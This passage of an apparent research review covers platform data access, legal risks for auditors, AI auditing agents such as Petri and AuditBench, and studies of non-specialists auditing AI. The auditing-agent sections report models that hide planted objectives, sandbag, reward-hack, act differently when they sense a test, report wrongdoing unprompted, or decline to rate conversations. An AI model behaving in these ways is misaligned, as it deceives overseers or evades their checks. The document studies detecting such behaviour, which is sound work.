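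4. Their own regulator can give an opinion, but the regulator in the platform's country decides. This is often Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the list in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán (2025).
5. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

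Journalists and campaign groups have a weaker claim to access than academics. The act's preamble allows a campaign group to count as a research organisation if it carries out scientific research, but a newsroom would normally need a university partner. The conditions for public data that the European Commission (2025) lists don't include belonging to a research organisation, but they do include independence from commercial interests, which a reporter at a commercial newspaper may find hard to prove. *Addressing the regulatory gap* calls for the EU to give campaign groups and investigative journalists access to platform data. It also notes that the EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right to data about AI systems such as hiring software.

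### How the first requests fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first refusals. Prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election, their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had spread political content on TikTok. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface didn't supply reliably, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

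The applicants requested access to the data on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had not met five of the seven conditions. Although they worked full-time at universities, they hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. They also hadn't said enough about their commercial independence, data security, why they needed the data or what they would publish.

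Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They wrote the application like a request for research funding, but submitting it began a legal procedure under Irish law. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. Even so, two members of the team had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure, so a small campaign group without lawyers would probably find the procedure harder than they did.

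In a 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers expected to make a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives a total of only 49 across the EU by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the website opened. Regulators had not approved any applications by 16 September, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's keynote.

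Disputes may continue after approval, because the act never defines "data". According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms interpret the word narrowly, as anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. If regulators accept that reading, approved researchers could still receive only the least flexible kind of records.

The Commission has gone further in enforcing the public-data route. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

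### Closed interfaces and the UK's proposals

Researchers once relied on free tools that platforms offered voluntarily. X withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to track popular posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Such closures can suddenly make a published method unusable, even if its code still works.

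A British taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, published its proposals for replacing this access in September 2026. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the taskforce's three recommendations: the government and regulators should clarify when researchers may scrape public web pages, data donation should become easier and more standardised, and Parliament should create an independent body to accredit researchers and manage secure access to platforms' data.

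The first two could help soonest, because people already scrape and donate data. The independent body would take longer, although a 2025 law already lets the government set up a system of access for online safety research. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, writes that decisions about its funding, governance and technical design still have to be made. A newsroom or union could use it only if accredited.

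### Legal risk for uninvited auditors

Auditors who can't get permission may scrape pages or create test accounts anyway. In the United States, they long feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If breaking a website's terms of use counted as either, an auditor who registered a fictitious jobseeker could be committing a crime.

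Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court because they wanted to test job sites with fictional accounts. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms did not in itself violate the act. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone created fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites.

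The criminal risk is therefore much smaller than it was in 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues recommended paying people instead of using automated accounts. But a company can still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ won early rulings that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the computer-misuse law, but a court later found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

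A platform can also shut auditors out without going to court. Ad Observer, a browser extension from New York University, let volunteers send researchers the political adverts they saw on Facebook and information about why they had been targeted. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official advert library and CrowdTangle.

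Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who hadn't consented, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the company to act. The agency replied that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The researchers lost their accounts even though the volunteers had agreed to donate their data. Zaccour and colleagues cite a similar case in which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch abandoned an investigation of Instagram under pressure from Facebook.

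Several proposals would protect auditors who act in good faith. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called on AI companies to promise not to sue these auditors or suspend their accounts, as long as they follow rules for disclosing what they find. A company could make this promise immediately, but it would bind only that company. The British taskforce suggests a safe harbour for scraping in the public interest, which could cover every platform but would need legislation. To help the people in the Ad Observer case, a law would have to stop platforms from closing auditors' accounts as well as from suing them.

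## Language models used to audit language models

In a paired test, the auditor turns a suspicion into a fixed set of inputs. This is harder with a chatbot or a software agent, because some harmful behaviour appears only after a long conversation or when the model can use tools such as email, and nobody can write out every conversation worth trying. Auditing agents, which are language models that question other language models, take over much of the search for such behaviour.

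### How Petri works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing agent. The user describes in ordinary language what to investigate. An auditor model then holds a conversation with the model under examination, called the target, and a judge model scores the conversation.

Anthropic used Petri to study, for example, whether models would report an organisation's wrongdoing without anyone asking them to. An audit like this has five steps:

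1. The user writes an instruction. It might tell the auditor to place the target in a fictional company, ask it to summarise some documents, and hide evidence of wrongdoing among them.
2. The auditor plans the scenario, invents the company and its documents, and writes to the target as if it were a human user.
3. If the target tries to use a tool, such as email, the auditor makes up the result, so no real message goes out. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
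4. The judge reads the whole record, including the abandoned attempts, and scores it for qualities such as deception and flattery. It explains any score above the minimum and points to the relevant messages.
5. A person reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and decides whether the judge was right.

In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report conduct described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act, when the company's leaders weren't involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious.

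### What the user has to supply

Petri comes with more than 170 instructions and 38 scoring scales, so a beginner doesn't have to write any. But the user needs paid access to the auditor, target and judge models, and has to start the audit by typing commands or writing a short Python program. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, warns that a full run takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". A full run can involve more than 5,000 turns, since each conversation can have up to 30. Meridian Labs advises beginners to start with a handful of instructions.

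Cheaper models can undermine an audit if they are too weak. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* says that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results, and that a weak judge can produce enough noise to hide real differences between targets. The user also has to decide which results to believe.

In its launch announcement, *Petri*, Anthropic wrote "We want more people to audit models", but it offered the tool to the "broader research community". On its other launch page, it said it hoped AI developers and safety researchers would adopt Petri. In 2026, when Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for testing AI, it described the wider set of tools as open to AI companies, independent researchers and governments. Most of these intended users already test models as part of their work.

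### Checking auditors with a planted behaviour

An audit that finds nothing wrong with a commercial model may have missed a fault, so researchers test auditors on models with a known fault. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave in a particular way and to hide it, and a second team tries to discover the behaviour without being told what it is.

In a 2025 game organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four human teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective. It had learned to pursue high scores from the system that graded its answers, even when this conflicted with what users wanted. Three teams discovered the objective.

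People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an auditing agent as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, reports that single agents solved the same game 13% of the time and tended to fix on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agents.

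Another agent, designed to search widely, found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to review.

Some faults are harder to find, such as a model deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) describes a game in which human auditors had to identify which of ten models were doing this. Sending inputs and reading outputs wasn't enough. According to the study, people were still better than agents at detecting this behaviour.

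### AuditBench and the choice of tools

A game with one model can't show whether a method works on other faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents that described it. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

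The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent examined each target 16 times with each set-up, a total of 896 runs per set-up.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
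|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting techniques, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the target | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the target's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues call the main problem a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it alone but fail to help an agent that has to choose and use it.

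Agents often neglected useful tools, and other tools distracted them. In two thirds of the runs where agents had to operate one of the prompting techniques themselves, they never tried it. Agents with Petri's summaries correctly identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they found a hidden commitment to animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries, because they relied on the summaries and questioned the target much less.

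Agents also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour made the target more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this change, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

Tools that examine a model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but on average they worked slightly worse than ordinary chat on models with the stronger training against confession. But in the 2025 game, such tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' success. AuditBench is more encouraging for outsiders, who usually can't access a model's internals or its training data.

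The success rate depended as much on how researchers planted the behaviour as on the tools. It averaged 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type best resembles a commercial model with an accidental fault, so these figures can't predict how often a real audit would succeed. A stronger agent might also use the tools better.

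The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model in AuditBench had something to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test that included an unaltered model. When the instructions forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, an auditor that didn't know the answer rarely concluded there was no hidden goal. It usually named a vague, harmless goal that could describe almost any model. Auditing games also need models with nothing to find to catch such errors. Anthropic included two, alongside three set up to commit sabotage, in a game where a human auditor worked with an agent.

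### How extra material changes the result

Many models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Petri's developers have therefore tried to make its scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewriting the instructions and adding a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. These changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. They also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so hard to notice that the targets missed them.

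Anthropic later gave the auditor real material from deployed systems, such as their instructions and tool definitions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help also changes how much misbehaviour an audit finds. They gave Petri's auditor either the codebase of an existing program or records of how the target had behaved on a related test.

The clearest effect was on reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more reward hacking. Each average comes from 20 conversations, except one from 18.

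| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The codebase sharply reduced the scores when Grok 4.5 was the auditor. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were already close to the minimum without the codebase, so they could fall only slightly. In a second experiment, which used a different scenario and a library of codebases, scores fell in three of the four pairs.

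Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations. The codebase may have tied the auditor to a scenario that was poor at provoking the behaviour, in which case the audit missed a real problem. Or the more realistic setting may have made the target less inclined to cheat, in which case the original audit exaggerated the problem. The judges found the scenarios more realistic in the two pairs where scores fell sharply, which fits the second explanation. But Slater and colleagues didn't formally test this difference in realism, and the difference doesn't establish that the added realism caused the fall.

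Scores rose in all four pairs when the auditor received the earlier records, but it also received a summary of the related test, and in a follow-up experiment that summary alone produced most of the increase. The records made no clear difference in the second scenario. Neither the records nor the summary had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours studied, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wanted a bad change to the code.

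These choices could affect which model someone buys. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor and no extra material, Grok looked worse than DeepSeek, but with the codebase it looked slightly better. Both differences were small enough to be chance, but a buyer who ran only one version of the audit could still rank the models wrongly.

Refusals can distort results as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked some of the audits about harmful instructions as a possible cybersecurity risk, so Slater and colleagues excluded that auditor from their analysis of this behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 conversations. Most of those 126 concerned weapons or hacking, so an audit that relied on this judge alone would have lost many of its most serious cases.

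### Comparing scores without known answers

A public body choosing a chatbot can't plant a fault in each candidate, and it may have no established safety test in its language. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ask in *When No Benchmark Exists* what would make the candidates' scores comparable in these conditions. Like Petri, their tool SimpleAudit has an auditor, a target and a judge, but it uses a fixed set of scenarios and can run entirely on the user's own computers.

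The judge gives each scenario a grade *s* from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. With *N* scenarios, the overall score is:

Score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / (4*N*)

An average can hide serious failures. Suppose one model gets a 3 in all eight scenarios, while another gets a 4 in six and a 0 in two. Both score 75, but the second fails severely in a quarter of the scenarios. SimpleAudit therefore reports the share of zeros separately.

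Gautam and colleagues propose three checks before anyone compares scores, and tried them on eight Norwegian scenarios:

- The scores should distinguish a model from a copy altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a random run of the original outscored a random run of the copy at least 89% of the time.
- The target should affect the scores more than the auditor or judge does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target's influence was 0.52, the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25.
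- The scores should be stable when the user repeats the audit. For unaltered models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away.

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the nine runs were among the same ten and the two averages were bound to be close. If the 8.3 points reflect how much single runs vary, the average of ten new runs would have a standard error of roughly 3 points, so a 5-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

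The strongest auditor isn't always the best one for comparing models. A weak auditor puts too little pressure on the target models, but a very strong one made them all fail so often that the differences between them disappeared. Judges, however, have to be capable. The smallest judge gave a good or nearly good grade to 44% of the cases that a leading model had rated as serious failures, compared with about 10% for the two larger local judges.

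Petri passed the same three checks when Gautam and colleagues used its score for "concerning" behaviour. But only about a third of its 38 scales helped to compare the models, and users have to choose which to use and how to combine them. Petri also processed about 1.7 times as much text as the competing tool, which raises the cost. Gautam and colleagues built that tool, so they aren't neutral, but Petri's developers also describe its scores as mainly useful for relative comparisons.

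To demonstrate SimpleAudit, the researchers compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use in Norwegian public services. The largest Borealis model scored 43.7 out of 100, 6 points more than the Gemma model of the same size, and failed severely in 15.3% of cases, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But on questions about language, Borealis failed severely more often than Gemma at three of the four sizes tested. An agency would have to decide which results mattered most and whether a score of 43.7 was good enough. Passing the three checks doesn't establish that the scenarios represent the problems the agency's users would face.

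### What plain-language instructions change

Plain-language instructions remove one obstacle for people outside research. One of Meridian Labs' examples is the single sentence "See if the target can infer its cutoff date". A teacher could describe how pupils try to get a homework assistant to write their essays, and the scenario would probably be more realistic than a researcher's.

Anthropic advises testing each draft of an instruction for the auditor model on several models, reading the conversations and revising the draft. When an instruction was vague, the auditor often filled the gaps with unrealistic details.

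Interpreting the scores requires more expertise. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to look first at the scores that measure the audit itself, which indicate whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, the conversation became repetitive, the target noticed the test and the situation was plausible. If any of them is poor, the user should read the conversation before drawing conclusions about the target. It also recommends comparing runs instead of interpreting a single score, because a 4 out of 10 has no fixed meaning.

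False alarms add to the work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain real misbehaviour, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so the total of 67 flags would be more than three times the true number of cases.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If a homework assistant gives a child dangerous medical advice in one conversation, a teacher can recognise the danger without any statistics. They would only need to check that the audit tested the assistant as pupils use it, with the same hidden instructions. To claim that the assistant does this often, or more often than a rival product, they would need repeated runs, a fixed auditor and judge, and a way to estimate the judge's errors. Plain language makes it easier for non-specialists to find examples, but it removes little of the difficulty of measuring how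 common a behaviour is.

### Who has used auditing agents

The best-documented government user of Petri is the UK's AI Security Institute. It used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The institute's staff are specialists, however, and according to Meridian Labs they now help to develop the tool, so the institute is no longer simply an outside user.

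Slater and colleagues also used Petri for their experiments, and they cite an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 that used it.

There is much less evidence that other public bodies or campaign groups use these tools. One of SimpleAudit's authors works at the Norwegian Directorate of Health, but the Norwegian comparison was a demonstration, not a purchase, and doesn't show that the directorate uses the tool. Anthropic's announcements give only examples of Petri's users, none of which is a campaign group or newsroom.

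Public bodies may also hesitate to rely on a tool from a company whose products they are comparing. In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 on the overall measure of misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison. Gautam and colleagues argue that a tool for public purchasing is more credible if no vendor controls it, and Anthropic cited independence as a reason for handing Petri to Meridian Labs. But users still have to choose the auditor and judge models, and the strongest ones often come from the companies being audited.

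## What non-specialists do when given an audit tool

Petri accepts plain-language instructions, but most of its known users test models for a living. Other researchers have built audit tools for people without that background and watched them use the tools. The researchers usually recruited the participants, taught them the tool and chose the system to audit, so these studies are better evidence of what non-specialists can do than of what they would do unprompted.

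### IndieLabel: from 20 ratings to thousands

A user who thinks a content filter treats people like them unfairly can collect a few bad examples, but would have to rate thousands of comments to find out where else the filter goes wrong. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes IndieLabel, a web tool meant to remove most of that work from audits of Perspective API. Perspective scores comments for toxicity, and publishers have used it to hold comments for human review or reject them automatically.

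Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the line between toxic and acceptable.
2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a model that predicts how the user would rate a much larger set of comments.
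3. The user picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a string of related words.
4. A chart shows where the user's predicted ratings differ from Perspective's scores.
5. The user reads the comments behind the chart, selects examples and writes a report for the developers.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The second step uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations. Perspective's training data recorded each person's ratings separately instead of averaging them. If a user's 20 ratings resemble those of certain people in the data, the model predicts that the user would rate the rest as they did.

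Seventeen people without technical backgrounds tried the tool. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. They thought Perspective was too lenient on veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and too strict on slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it was unacceptable in their community however it was used. An IndieLabel report shows where one person's judgement differs from the system's, so a developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow.

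To audit a different filter with this method, someone would need a dataset that records many people's individual ratings. The predictions may also be poor for a user whose views resemble nobody else's in that dataset.

Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public version of IndieLabel in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Users could send their reports to a database of AI flaws that the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains. The researchers name a lack of computing skills, time and resources as obstacles to audits by users. IndieLabel reduces all three obstacles, but people still have to hear about it and care about the particular filter it audits.

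### WeAudit and its optional forum

WeAudit, a 2025 platform for auditing image generators, relies on users to support one another. They can look at worked examples and at what other people have tried. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's six activities: exploring what to test, inspecting the images, reflecting on possible harms, reporting them, discussing the reports and verifying them.

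In the main study, 45 students audited for 40 minutes and then had optional access to a discussion forum for three weeks. Eighty-four crowdworkers checked the reports, and ten industry practitioners judged how useful the reports were. According to Park and colleagues, the users uncovered subtle failures that others had overlooked, and the practitioners were interested in making such reports part of their regular testing.

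Those results concern the quality of the audits. The forum was a better test of whether people would carry on, because it was voluntary. The relevant measures of uptake are how many of the 45 students came back and how many of them started a new audit. Good reports alone don't show uptake, since a few enthusiasts could have written most of them. Even heavy use would have been only partial evidence, because the researchers had already recruited the students and taught them the tool.

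### AI help for 71 student auditors

Some newer tools use AI to suggest what to test. *Vipera* (2025) compared versions of a tool for auditing image generators with and without such suggestions. In one group of 12 people, the suggestions sharply reduced the mental effort of auditing. From the logs, the tool also seems to have helped participants create more criteria for judging the images. A visual guide to the images seemed to improve the audits too, but may have made users feel more pressed for time.

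Lower effort doesn't guarantee a better audit. Park and colleagues tested whether AI help also leads people to find more failures. Their system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, gives the auditor three AI helpers. One suggests tests, another flags possible failures in the finished conversation, and the third drafts a report. The auditor can edit or reject anything the helpers produce.

In February 2026, 71 students on one course at an American university audited a shopping assistant built for the study. Most had never tried to make an AI system fail. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the helpers and 12 minutes without, and about half had the helpers first.

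| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts, all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

An attempt was one message to the assistant, and it counted as a success if the student judged the reply to be a failure of the kind they were looking for. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help than without it, and six had a lower one. The other 35 had no successes with or without help.

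The 35 students who found nothing weren't necessarily worse auditors than the rest, because twelve minutes was too short to tell who could audit. Students made only about three or four attempts without help and four or five with it. If all 71 had made the average number of attempts, with the average chance of success on each, about 28 would still have found nothing.

A more serious problem is that the students judged their own success after seeing the AI helper's opinion. Suppose 15% of the assistant's replies were faulty with or without a helper. Students who noticed 30% of the faults would report a success rate of 4.5%. If a helper pointed out the faults and they noticed 90%, they would report 13.5%. The reported rate would triple because the students spotted more failures, even if they were no better at provoking them. Students may also have accepted some false alarms. Park and colleagues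 acknowledge that the study can't separate these effects, and suggest asking experts to judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without editing them. One said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Some of the drafts may have needed no changes, but a developer who received the unedited reports couldn't assume that each reflected a considered human judgement.

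The evidence about the AI's verdicts is harder to interpret. The second helper flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and the student's label for the type of failure matched the AI's in 264 of those. But the students counted only 51 attempts as successes, so they can't have agreed that all 264 were real failures. The students' severity ratings are better evidence that the AI influenced them. These matched the AI's ratings in 81% of the flagged attempts, and the students gave high ratings about three times as often with help as without it.

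The suggested tests had a more mixed effect. With them, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of test instead of 2.5. But as a group, the students had covered every kind without suggestions, so the gain matters more to someone auditing alone than to a company pooling the work of 71 people. Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had. Six said the suggestions had steered their thinking, and one of these noticed that their own later tests were similar in style to the suggested ones.

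Students could ignore the suggestions, and 21 did. Another 33 used only the suggestions, and 17 combined them with their own tests. This is the closest the study comes to evidence about voluntary use, but it concerns one feature of a classroom exercise.

### Teenagers before and after a lesson

In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues ran two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and paid them $10 an hour. Many came through after-school science and technology programmes, and most had some computing experience.

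The researchers first asked the teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions by getting results that were wrong, objectionable or harmful. They then had a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI and repeated the exercise in about half the time. Finally, they tried a tool that placed images from two descriptions side by side and guided them through a report.

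In the first round, the teenagers drew on whatever they knew well. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated garment weren't real stitches, and another who knew about sharks recognised that a picture showed the wrong species. Others tried slang and memes that adults might not have known. The workshops took place in the week before a US presidential election, which probably explains some of the many political tests.

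After the lesson, the share of tests about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11.4% to 48.4%, while the share of fact checks fell from 16.7% to 4.7%. Every report made with the comparison tool was about identity.

Solyst and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that the teenagers had begun to think about AI's social effects as well as its technical faults. That is plausible, but the lesson had used examples of racial and gender bias, and the tool's introduction had shown pairs such as an American man and an African man with their cars. The teenagers may have followed these examples. No comparison group repeated the exercise without a lesson, so the study can't separate the lesson's effect from that of practice.

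The researchers agreed that there was a harm in 19 of the 20 reports written with the tool, and found the reasoning compelling in 18. This is good evidence that teenagers can recognise and explain a bias after a short introduction, but weaker evidence that the tool improves audits overall, because directing everyone towards identity could make them miss the finding about crochet. The tool also changed the mood. The teenagers had laughed and compared results during the open exercise, but they used the tool more individually and most often reported surprise and disgust.

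### Teachers who wanted a different tool

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i what they would want from an audit tool. Each teacher attended one of four one-hour workshops in March 2025 and sketched their ideas. Unlike the teenagers, who tried a tool that researchers had already designed, the teachers had no working tool to try.

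Biased AI output was a practical concern for the teachers because Hawaii requires public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture and is also encouraging them to adopt AI. Fifteen of the 22 teachers already used AI in their teaching, and half said they had come across biased output. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and found that it confused two stories about Maui, a figure from Hawaiian legend.

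The teachers' ideas fell into three groups:

- Tracing sources. A general-purpose tool might link a claim to a document, but some teachers also wanted to know who had taught the document's author. Traditional stories and proverbs have several legitimate versions, so they judged a version partly by the line of teachers behind it.
- Showing perspectives. Teachers wanted to see whose view of history an answer presented and whose it left out, for example when it described the American takeover of Hawai'i without the perspective of its queen.
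- Flagging problems. Teachers wanted conspicuous warnings that pupils would notice, and a way for pupils to flag and categorise biases themselves.

The first request is the hardest to meet with existing tools. Someone would have to build and maintain a collection of trusted sources, including some that nobody has digitised. Teachers in a Hawaiian-language programme were also wary of putting their materials online, where hostile people could misuse them.

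The workshops also showed that even local teachers can miss problems. Many participants found an AI-generated maths puzzle about picking pineapples offensive because of the fruit's association with colonisation, but some saw no bias. Some hadn't heard of the traditional bamboo stamp that an image generator had drawn wrongly. Zhao and colleagues therefore sketched a browser extension that would let less experienced teachers flag an output and pass it to someone with more cultural knowledge. Participants didn't agree on who should run it. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

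Zhao and colleagues planned to build a general-purpose tool for teachers in Hawai'i, but dropped the idea because they came to believe it would misrepresent knowledge that depends on local relationships. That was a useful result from four hours of workshops, but requests for a feature don't show that people would use it. The teachers had volunteered to attend after school, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The teachers also worried that double-checking every answer would add to their work, and an audit tool could do the same.

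People can also contribute judgement without testing anything. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) asked 110 people to assess written descriptions of 13 systems that inform government decisions. Their risk assessments were in line with experts' severity ratings, but participants who recognised a bias didn't always prioritise it when considering the system's design. The study supports consulting the public about which harms matter, but it can't show whether the same people could find those harms in a running system.

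### What the comparisons can establish

| Study | Participants | Time | Main comparison or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndieLabel | 17 non-technical users | About half an hour per audit | Problems found in earlier expert audits |
| WeAudit | 45 students | 40 minutes, then three weeks of optional forum access | Assessments by crowdworkers and practitioners |
| Human-Agent Audit Collaboration | 71 students | 12 minutes with AI help, 12 without | The same students without help |
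| Youth workshops | 17 teenagers | Two hours | The same teenagers before a lesson |
| Hawai'i workshops | 22 teachers | One hour | None, as there was no working tool |

The study of 71 students has the strongest comparison, because each student worked both with and without help, in a balanced order. WeAudit has the better check on quality, because people other than the auditors assessed the reports. A study that used both methods would show much more clearly whether a tool improves audits.

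A study that gives people an audit tool tests usability, meaning whether they can complete an audit once they have the tool, the time and some instruction. Whether people would take up the tool on their own depends on several things that these studies supplied. The researchers recruited the participants, so nobody had to discover the tool. They set aside time for auditing, and in several cases paid for that time or ran the audit in a class. They also kept the software running, and at least one person was certain to look at the results.

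Suppose a school district offers an audit tool to 1,000 teachers. Of these, 200 try it, 150 complete an audit, and 15 are still using it six months later. Of the teachers who tried the tool, 75% completed an audit, which would look excellent in a usability study. But only 1.5% of those offered it were still using it after six months, and the district needs this second figure to decide whether to pay for another year.

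Usability studies are still worth doing first, since nobody will adopt a tool they can't operate. For some purposes, they also closely resemble actual use. Stanford HAI reports that Lam would like developers to invite people from affected communities to audit systems before release. A company that did this would recruit people, show them the tool and read their reports, much as the researchers did. The results from the 17 IndieLabel participants are therefore reasonable evidence of how such a panel might perform, but poor evidence of what an annoyed commenter would do at home.

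Eticas Foundation, an organisation that campaigns for algorithmic accountability, objects that many proposals for user audits shift the burden to individuals who may not have the technical knowledge to build a case. Participants who used IndieLabel or attended the youth workshops produced credible reports with a little guidance, which partly answers the concern about knowledge. Their results don't resolve the concern about burden, because the researchers had arranged for them to have the time.

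### What a test of uptake would need

Participants would have to be free to ignore the tool. Researchers could offer it to everyone in an existing group, such as a union or the teachers in a district, instead of advertising for volunteers. Any payment should be for answering occasional questions, and people who never opened the tool should get as much as those who used it every week.

Participants should also choose a system they already deal with and a question whose answer affects what they do next. The Hawai'i teachers wanted to decide whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI at all, and rarely talked about changing AI companies' products. People are more likely to use a tool that helps with those decisions than one that only produces a report for the developer.

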